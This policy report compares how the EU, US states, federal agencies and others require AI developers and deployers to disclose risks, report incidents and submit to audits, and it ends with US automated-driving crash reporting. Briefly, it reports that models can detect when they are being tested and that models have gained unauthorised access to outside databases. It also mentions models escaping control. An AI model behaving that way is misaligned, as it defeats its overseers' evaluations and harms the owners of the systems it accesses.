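# What governments require from AI companies: disclosure, incident reporting and independent audits compared

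## Why do governments need information from AI companies, and how can they get it?

Governments use disclosure and audit rules, set out in laws and agreements, to learn what AI companies are building, how they test it and what goes wrong. A developer, the organisation that trains an AI model (EU law says "provider"), knows what went into the model, which dangerous abilities it found in testing and how the model failed afterwards. A government deciding whether to restrict that model may have little more than what the developer chose to publish. China, the European Union, South Korea and several US states have passed laws that make companies share some of what they know. The United Kingdom, Australia and the US federal government rely mainly on guidance and voluntary agreements. Much recent legislation concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which legislators usually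 define by the amount of computation used to train them.

### What companies know

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a developer could usefully tell a government, including plans for coming training runs, the results of internal evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). Public records are a poor substitute for this information. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 2,000 reports when the paper was written, but it covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. Aviation authorities can inspect new aircraft technology and financial regulators get privileged access to new products, but AI regulators have had to guess, sometimes badly. For example, early drafts of the EU AI Act did not address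 foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

In a 2024 index, major AI developers disclosed more about the risks of their models than about what they had done to reduce them, and less still about what happened after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the index, which scored 14 developers on what they disclose to the public. The average was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures against those risks, and 15% for the effects of models once people use them. These figures are old for this field, and they don't count anything companies told governments in private.

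AI companies have ordinary reasons to keep quiet. Details of training help competitors, descriptions of unfixed weaknesses help attackers, and an admission that a model caused harm may come up in a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, where the suppression of independent research left consumers uninformed, and energy companies that did not fully share what they knew about climate change. They say they do not ascribe the same motives to AI companies, many of which have themselves called for transparency. But the comparison holds even without bad motives, because a company that does most of the research on its own product also decides which results to release.

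Disclosure rules cannot give governments all the information they need, because some of it is not yet known even to the companies. Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers do not fully understand their own models. Outside researchers might find the remaining faults, but companies' terms of service have often forbidden safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for this kind of work.

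### Trust but verify

The California report followed Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have imposed much heavier duties, including a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. Newsom then asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on what to do instead. Their report, published in June 2025, addresses what an international panel of AI scientists had called the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on limited evidence may impose ineffective rules, but one that waits for firm evidence may have no time to respond if capabilities jump suddenly.

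The report proposes starting with rules designed mainly to produce evidence. Companies would describe their risks and precautions, because they know the technology best. Others would then check those descriptions. Independent evaluators would test the models, employees could report misconduct without losing their jobs, and incident reports would show where precautions had failed. Legislators could use the resulting record to decide whether stricter rules are justified. This first step should also cost fairly little, since companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so not much would be lost if the danger turned out to be smaller than feared.

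The main weakness of reports of harm is that they arrive after the harm. That is tolerable for faults that recur on a small scale, which is how aviation safety improves, but much less so for a rare catastrophe, where the first report could come too late to matter. Bommasani and colleagues partly meet this objection by arguing that simulations, adversarial tests and theory also count as evidence, just as people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. They also concede that transparency alone doesn't guarantee accountability or redress.

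*Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere (2026), describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies get powers to verify the claims. California turned this idea into law with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). Disclosure is more developed than verification. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces how legislators added a requirement to use an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage, so developers need only disclose whether they used one.

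Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the more basic complaint that the law does not require companies to mitigate the risks they find. CSIS lists risk mitigation among the obligations common to all the frameworks it compared, but says the developer determines "whether and when" to apply the measures. Most of the complaint therefore still holds, because a company can comply by explaining its choices well, even if those choices are poor.

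Ziosi reports that by November 2026, models had exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. This evidence makes waiting harder to defend than it was when Newsom commissioned the report.

### Five ways to get the information

The simplest instrument is standing disclosure, a duty to publish or file certain information without being asked. From 1 January 2027, New York will require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a written account of how they assess and limit severe risks, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Anyone can then compare companies' promises and later hold each company to what it published. But a framework does not show whether staff follow it when a launch date is close.

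An incident report covers a single event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. Under the same New York law, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that this period starts when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe. Governments can learn from these reports about failures that no test predicted. But a company can only report what it notices, so a developer with poor monitoring will have little to report and may look safer than a careful rival. Near misses can also fall outside the legal definition, although they often teach the same lessons with less harm.

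In an information request, a regulator asks one named company for specified documents or data. The UK government made voluntary requests when it asked leading AI companies about their safety practices and published the details, as Kolt and colleagues mention. The EU AI Act allows compulsory requests. The European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine those that give false answers. Requests provide more detail than published summaries and suit follow-up questions after an incident. They are limited by what the regulator already knows, because officials will not ask for the results of a test they have never heard of.

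Illinois will go further and require independent audits, in which an outside party examines a company against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to hire an auditor every year to check their compliance, a duty that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a first. An auditor can compare the published framework with internal records and catch a company that does not do what it claims. But if the framework is weak and the company follows it, an audit against that framework will find nothing wrong.

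Finally, the state can test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before release. Government testers do not depend on the company's account of what a model can do, and they can draw on national security expertise that a company lacks. But they learn little about how the company protects its models or what users do with them later. Bommasani and colleagues also cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in an evaluation may overstate how safe a model is in use.

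These instruments work better together than alone. An auditor needs a framework to audit against, and a regulator can use an incident report to decide which documents to demand. All of them depend on a government that can understand what it receives. Kolt and colleagues want the recipients to have secure systems, technical competence, the authority to act and enough independence to use that authority impartially, and they expect this capacity to take time to build. The contributor list of Ziosi shows the competition for qualified people. One of the three leaders of the 2025 California report now works at Anthropic, an adviser to the 2026 study is at OpenAI, and one of the study's writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

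### Who holds the information, and who checks it

Developers can give governments only part of the information they need. Deployers, which are organisations such as employers or hospitals that use AI systems in their own work, see things the developer may never hear about. A hospital knows which patients the system misjudged, while the developer knows how the model performed in tests and perhaps why it tends to fail that way. SB 53 and New York's law place their duties only on developers, and according to National Law Review, buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself bring a business under the New York rules. A regulator with access only to developers could therefore know a good deal about a model's abilities but very little about the people it affects.

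The gap widens when a developer releases a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, for anyone to download. The developer may then have no practical way to track how people use the model. Bommasani and colleagues suggest instead asking the services that host models for figures on downloads and usage.

Who evaluates a model matters as much as who holds the data. A company's own staff usually have the most access and can get problems fixed fastest, but they answer to the managers whose launch they might delay. An outside contractor brings a new perspective, but the company still controls the contract and often what the contractor may publish. Bommasani and colleagues reserve the term "third party" for evaluators with no such ties, and value them for their independence, their numbers and their range of backgrounds. But these evaluators have less access. An unpaid researcher with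 a public account sees a model's answers and nothing inside the company. Their report recommends that companies disclose how long outside evaluators had with a model, how deep their access went and who paid them, because readers otherwise can't tell what "externally tested" means.

### Legal status in December 2026

A binding law, a voluntary agreement and a bill can contain nearly identical wording, so the first thing to establish about any regime is its legal force. The table shows each regime's legal status as of 4 December 2026.

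| Regime | Status | Start date | Responsible authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Binding | 2 August 2025 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the Act | Published 10 July 2025 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Binding | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General |
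| New York RAISE Act | Binding, not yet in force | 1 January 2027 | Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT); Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, not yet in force | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| US federal pre-release testing | Voluntary | First agreements August 2024; executive order June 2026 | CAISI, for the testing agreements |
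| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed | None | None yet |
| China, Interim Measures for generative AI services | Binding | 15 August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries |
| UK model testing | Voluntary | November 2023 | AI Security Institute |
| Australia, Guidance for AI Adoption | Voluntary | October 2025 | National AI Centre |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Binding | 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT |

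The Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins both put its audit requirement in 2028. News summaries such as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* can make the dates easy to confuse because they mention the audits alongside the 2027 date.

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway. The White House has been trying to prevent this. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The White House's resistance to federal oversight softened a little after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access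 to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Officials considered requiring a government review before release, according to CSIS, but the order issued in June made participation voluntary.

Congress has not settled whether states may add their own requirements for AI companies. A Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The original bill would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, announced a revision that would keep stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes.

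## What must developers disclose about their models?

While Congress debates a federal standard, the most detailed disclosure duties for frontier developers come from the EU, California and New York. All three apply legal duties above a compute threshold, which is a set number of training operations, and the two states add a revenue test. A developer above the threshold must publish some documents and send others only to officials.

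### Who is covered

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The usual estimate for a training run is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter, for a total of about six.

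A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for its strictest duties, but well below the 10²⁶ that California and New York use. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above both thresholds.

The formula covers only the main training run. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), part of the final RAISE Act, contains the same rule. So a model that finishes its main run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations will cross the states' threshold if its developer spends another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. Both laws also cover a developer that has begun training and intends to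 pass the threshold, so it can't wait until release to find out whether it has duties.

Both states reserve most of their duties for "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The EU has no revenue test for its model duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that a company that has used 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU must follow the safety requirements unless the AI Office gives it a waiver.

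Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But compute is a rough guide to danger. Better training methods and cleaner data can produce the same abilities with less compute. A model can also become more capable after training if its developer lets it reason for longer or connects it to better tools, and neither adds to its training compute. A small model trained on biological data might pose a greater biological risk than a much larger chatbot.

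Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and an estimate of training compute should count only those. If the 1-trillion-parameter model above used 50 billion parameters per token, its training would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the EU line. Outsiders often can't check such a figure, because developers of leading models seldom publish the numbers that go into it.

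A revenue test also leaves a gap, because a laboratory with billions from investors but nothing yet to sell is not a large developer, whatever it has built. The California Legislature conceded in SB 53's findings that smaller companies might one day create catastrophic risks and that this might require another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Ziosi also lists coverage among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

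### What the EU requires

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, though the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute on other grounds, which partly covers risky models that efficient training keeps below the threshold. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

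Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, even those far below that threshold. A developer must keep technical documentation that covers the model's design and size, how it trained and tested the model, where the data came from, and how much computation and energy it used. It must give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must also give companies that build products on the model a separate set of documents about the model's abilities and limits. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation requirements unless their models pose systemic risk.

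Developers must publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's template, they list the main datasets, the kinds of data they licensed or collected from users, and the web domains from which they took the most content. A newspaper could learn that a developer had copied material from its site, but not whether a particular article was in the training set, because the template doesn't require detail below the level of collections and domains. Article 53 also requires developers to have a policy for complying with copyright law.

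For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Carrying out these duties creates records that the Commission can later demand, although most of the duties don't require developers to publish anything.

The Code of Practice makes the Article 55 duties more specific. Its signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and, normally before releasing a model, a Model Report. In the report, the developer describes the model and its test results, and explains what precautions it has taken and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer also includes any reports from outside evaluators, and must keep the Model Report up to date after release. It publishes summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the AI Office may receive a good deal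 of information that the public does not see.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter, according to Kodama and Chen, while Meta has declined. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests comparing the company's own measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

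Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents required by Articles 53 and 55 and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. The AI Office may talk to the developer informally before the Commission sends a formal request. Article 92 also lets the Commission test models. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it made its first information requests that month.

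The Model Reports should make these requests more useful, because officials can learn from them which tests to ask about. However, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance any models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

### What California requires

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover internal governance and incident response. The law concerns catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level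 help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

This definition excludes many harms. For example, it would not cover a chatbot giving thousands of people bad medical advice, because that harm doesn't come from a single incident of the kind it specifies. The EU Code is broader in one respect, because the risks its signatories must assess include harmful manipulation, according to Kodama and Chen.

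SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework every year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law allows it to weaken its commitments this way. Readers can compare the two versions and criticise the company, but the state can then hold it only to the new one.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, as well as a website and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in a system card, which many developers already publish with a model,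 so the extra work may be small.

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a model used only inside the company needs none. This could be a serious gap, since a company may use its most capable model internally for months before release and give it access to the company's code and computers. SB 53 partly fills the gap by requiring large developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

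Officials could learn about a model's risks from these summaries before the public knows the model exists, but how much the summaries contain depends heavily on the company. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer assesses internal risks, but does not specify which tests to run or how often. The state receives only a summary of the company's assessment, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power like the Commission's to demand the underlying evidence.

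### What New York adds

New York's RAISE Act differed more from California's SB 53 when Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025. She signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the rest also matches SB 53, including the transparency reports and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

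Wiley describes New York's safety framework requirement as using the same language as California's, while Kodama and Chen say New York demands more detail. The statute supports Kodama and Chen. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) has developers describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, and California's SB 53 lacks those words. How much the difference matters will depend on the new state office that administers New York's law, which can issue regulations and may require additional reports. A developer could satisfy both states with one framework if it meets New York's requirement.

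The larger addition is a registration requirement. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years, while a publicly traded company need only name owners of 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. They also share the cost of running the office.

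These filings give New York a list of the companies it is supposed to supervise, with a named person at each who has to answer its questions, but they contain little information about the models. New York must publish the list, which will let outsiders notice if an obvious candidate is missing. SB 53 has no equivalent register, so California depends on developers to recognise that they are above the thresholds and start filing.

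### Who sees the documents, and the penalties

The table separates public disclosures from those made only to officials. Both state laws let developers redact published documents, for example to protect trade secrets. The EU penalty in the table is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Disclosure | Who must make it | Who sees it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
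| EU notification | Developers above 10²⁵ operations | Commission; the public gets a list of models | €15 million or 3% |
| EU technical documentation | Developers of general-purpose models, with an open-source exemption | Authorities on request; business customers get a separate version | €15 million or 3% |
| EU training-data summary | Developers of general-purpose models | Public | €15 million or 3% |
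| EU Model Report | Signatories of the Code | AI Office; the public sometimes gets a summary | None for breaking the Code itself; €15 million or 3% for breaking the Act |
| Answer to an EU information request | The developer named in the request | Commission | €15 million or 3% |
| California safety framework | Large frontier developers | Public | $1 million per violation |
| California transparency report | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones | Public | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
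| California internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York safety framework | Large frontier developers | Public | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| New York transparency report | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones | Public | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |
| New York internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | State office, which may share it with other agencies | $1 million, then $3 million |
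| New York disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | State office; the public gets a list of filers | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees; other penalties may apply |

Both states exempt the internal-use summaries from their public records laws, so a journalist can't obtain them by filing a records request. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* sets out the New York exemption, which still applies when the office passes a report to another agency.

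The maximum penalties differ greatly. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU ceiling would be $600 million. California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue. New York's maximum for a repeat violation, which the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) puts at $3 million, would be 0.015%. Several violations could add up to more, and a public lawsuit would hurt the company in other ways. But a $1 million fine would do little to deter a developer that expected to lose a major customer by telling the truth.

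The rules on false information also differ. The Commission can fine a developer that negligently gives an incomplete answer to a formal request. In California and New York, the ban on materially false or misleading statements does not apply to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. This protects a company whose honest risk estimate turns out wrong, which seems fair given how uncertain these estimates are. It will also make some misleading statements hard to punish, because the company can plausibly claim it believed them.

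SB 53 requires all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and avoid misleading statements, but its civil penalty applies only to large ones. A smaller developer that published a false account of its safety tests would break the law without facing that penalty, though it might still be liable under other laws.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the SB 53 penalty, and he must first learn of a possible violation. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Kodama and Chen add that a general California law protects other employees who report violations. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). He alleges that the company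 misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards.

### What the federal government can demand

The US federal government required reports from frontier developers before either state did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

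The order set a threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Officials would therefore have heard about specialised biological models that a single threshold would have missed. Reports went to the government, not the public. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made reporting quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised it.

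No general federal disclosure requirement has replaced it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can still demand information because its powers cover most businesses. It can order companies to answer detailed questions for an industry study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. When it investigates a suspected violation, it can demand documents and testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime.

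The FTC used its general powers to open an inquiry into AI developers in 2026. An inquiry like this may uncover more than a California transparency report, since the agency can ask for emails and internal test results. But it is a poor replacement for regular reporting, because the FTC chooses when and whom to ask, most of what it collects stays confidential, and it focuses mainly on deception, unfair practices and competition rather than catastrophic risk. The state laws may help the FTC, because once a developer has published a safety framework, the agency can compare those claims with what the company did and treat a serious mismatch as possible deception.

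In June 2026 OpenAI proposed putting the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then barring states from making their own rules, a plan the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes as "reverse federalism". This would extend the present disclosure duties to the whole country. It would also prevent California from adding the new duties its governor now wants.

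### Should companies report how they use their computing power?

On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom released recommendations for a stronger California law. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared them with advice from four outside experts. One proposal would make AI companies report quarterly how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems that do AI research. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan, says he cares most about this proposal. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also reports that developers would have to disclose the computing resources they use to automate AI development.

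The proposal responds to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state should have the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. As Wiblin describes it, the cap would limit the fraction of a company's computing power that goes to AI systems doing research. The state would need to know that fraction to enforce the limit, so the reports would have to come first.

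Computing power figures would also be a new kind of disclosure. The internal-use summaries under SB 53 give a company's opinion of its own risks, which is hard to compare with another company's. A figure for computing power would let officials see, for example, that one developer's share had risen from 10% to 40% in a year while its rivals' had barely changed. They could then ask why before anything had gone wrong. The figure would not show whether the research was dangerous, and a company with a low share might be running the more worrying project.

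Defining AI research will be difficult. Suppose an AI agent writes software that a company uses both in a product and to train its next model. The company could count that work as product development and report a lower figure for AI research. Wiblin raises this problem himself and wants a definition that companies can't get around by relabelling the work. Auditors with access to computing records could check the classification, but they would need clear rules.

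A cap on the share of computing power that AI systems use for research would also let the absolute amount grow a great deal. If a company doubles its total computing power and keeps the share at 20%, its AI systems will have twice as much for research. Reports should therefore include both the absolute amount and the share, and a limit meant to slow recursive self-improvement would probably need to address both.

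None of this is law. California's legislators return on 7 December, and they could drop the idea or pass only the reporting duty. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the recommendations, but according to Wiblin, the parts he named did not include the cap. A law passed ordinarily next year would take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Becerra could also call a special session, and a law passed there by simple majority would take effect about three months after the session ended.

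## What must organisations that use AI record and report?

A developer's transparency report describes a model before most people have used it. The model's effects then depend on how deployers use it, and their records can show whom it affected, in what setting and how often. Suppose 300 employers buy the same program for screening job applications. Only the employers know how many people applied, whom the program rejected and how often a recruiter overruled it. One employer may have staff read every application anyway, while another lets the program reject people automatically. With the same error rate, far more people would wrongly miss out on an interview at the second company.

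### What the EU will require

The EU AI Act sets detailed rules for deployers of high-risk systems. It classifies systems as high-risk by their purpose, not by compute. Some high-risk systems are stand-alone, with uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Others are built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery.

Most of these rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products. The delay covers most of the high-risk obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

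Even then, many older systems will be exempt. A system on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A developer therefore has a reason to start selling before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

The table shows how the Act divides the work.

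| Duty | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build the system to record events automatically; keep any logs it controls for at least six months | Keep any logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Assign trained people with the authority to do so |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | None | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies using AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance |
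| EU database | Register most stand-alone systems before selling them | Public authorities register their use |
| Monitoring after sale | Collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use | Watch how the system works and tell the developer about risks |

Six months is a short time to keep logs, given some of the harms the Act is meant to address. A rejected applicant may not suspect discrimination until much later, and a pattern across several hiring rounds could take years to appear. Other laws may require longer retention, but the logs often contain personal data, which is a reason not to keep them indefinitely.

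The Act requires deployers to appoint competent people to oversee the system, but it does not generally require them to record how often those people overrule it. That figure would help regulators decide where to investigate. If reviewers accept 999 of every 1,000 recommendations, either the system is very good or nobody is really reviewing it. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, and requires their logs to show who checked the results.

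In a fundamental-rights impact assessment, a deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often. The deployer must also say which groups the system will affect, how it might harm them, who will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. The deployer does this before first use and sends the results to a national regulator. The assessment is a forecast. The deployer must update it when the facts change, but the Act doesn't require a yearly count of decisions or errors.

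Public authorities add a summary of the assessment to the EU database, but private banks do not, so a bank's customers may never see what it told the regulator. Police, migration and border-control entries go into a section closed to the public.

Developers are mainly responsible for monitoring AI systems after sale, but deployers have much of the evidence. The Act lets developers use data from deployers but doesn't require deployers to hand over everything a developer might want, so much of what they share will depend on their contract. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system could agree or refuse to share its error records.

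### How car companies report crashes

The EU's rules are still a year away, so the best evidence on deployment reporting comes from cars. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. IIHS (2026), a road-safety institute funded by insurers, calls this the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind. NHTSA already had the power to order such reports, so it did not need a new law.

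The order covers two kinds of technology. Driver-assistance systems can steer and control speed together, but a human must keep watching the road. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, applies only to the carmakers, equipment suppliers and fleet operators it names, so private drivers have no duty to report. There are now 106 named companies, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

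A company has five days to report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash that leaves a vehicle needing a tow also counts. Under the 30-second rule, a company must still report such a crash if its software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

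The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. A company that fails to report on time, fully and truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. The changes took effect on 16 June.

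| Event | Before the change | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or a vulnerable road user involved | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days, update the next month if facts change |
| Tow-away with driver assistance, no other trigger | Report within five days | No report |
| Minor crash with automated driving | Report monthly | Report monthly, unless another vehicle hit the automated one and damage is probably $1,000 or less |
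| Month without a crash | Report confirming this | No report |
| Several companies connected to one crash | Each reports | One report is usually enough |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains why the agency dropped the one-day deadline. To meet it, companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, but the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly serious crash. The agency estimates that the new version of the reporting requirement will take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

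The five-day deadline seems reasonable if nobody was reading the reports sooner. Ending the monthly confirmations may prove a worse decision. When a company reported "no crashes", NHTSA could check the statement and punish the company if it was false. Now a company that files no report may have had no crashes or may have failed to notice one.

### What NHTSA did with the reports

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes involving automated driving systems from July 2021 to June 2025. Thousands more reports involve driver assistance. NHTSA now expects about 9,574 reports a year for the two technologies combined, including updates to earlier reports.

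NHTSA uses the crash reports mainly to decide what to investigate. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the reports prompted an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas in October 2024. Investigators looked at whether Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, failed to recognise when poor visibility had impaired it and to warn the driver. The preliminary stage lasted until March 2026. Without the reports, NHTSA might have learned of such crashes one at a time from complaints and the news, with no easy way to connect them.

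NHTSA has also acted against incomplete reporting. In September 2024 Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to pay $1.5 million because its reports had left out that one of its cars dragged a pedestrian after hitting her. Other evidence of the crash, including video from the car, revealed the omission.

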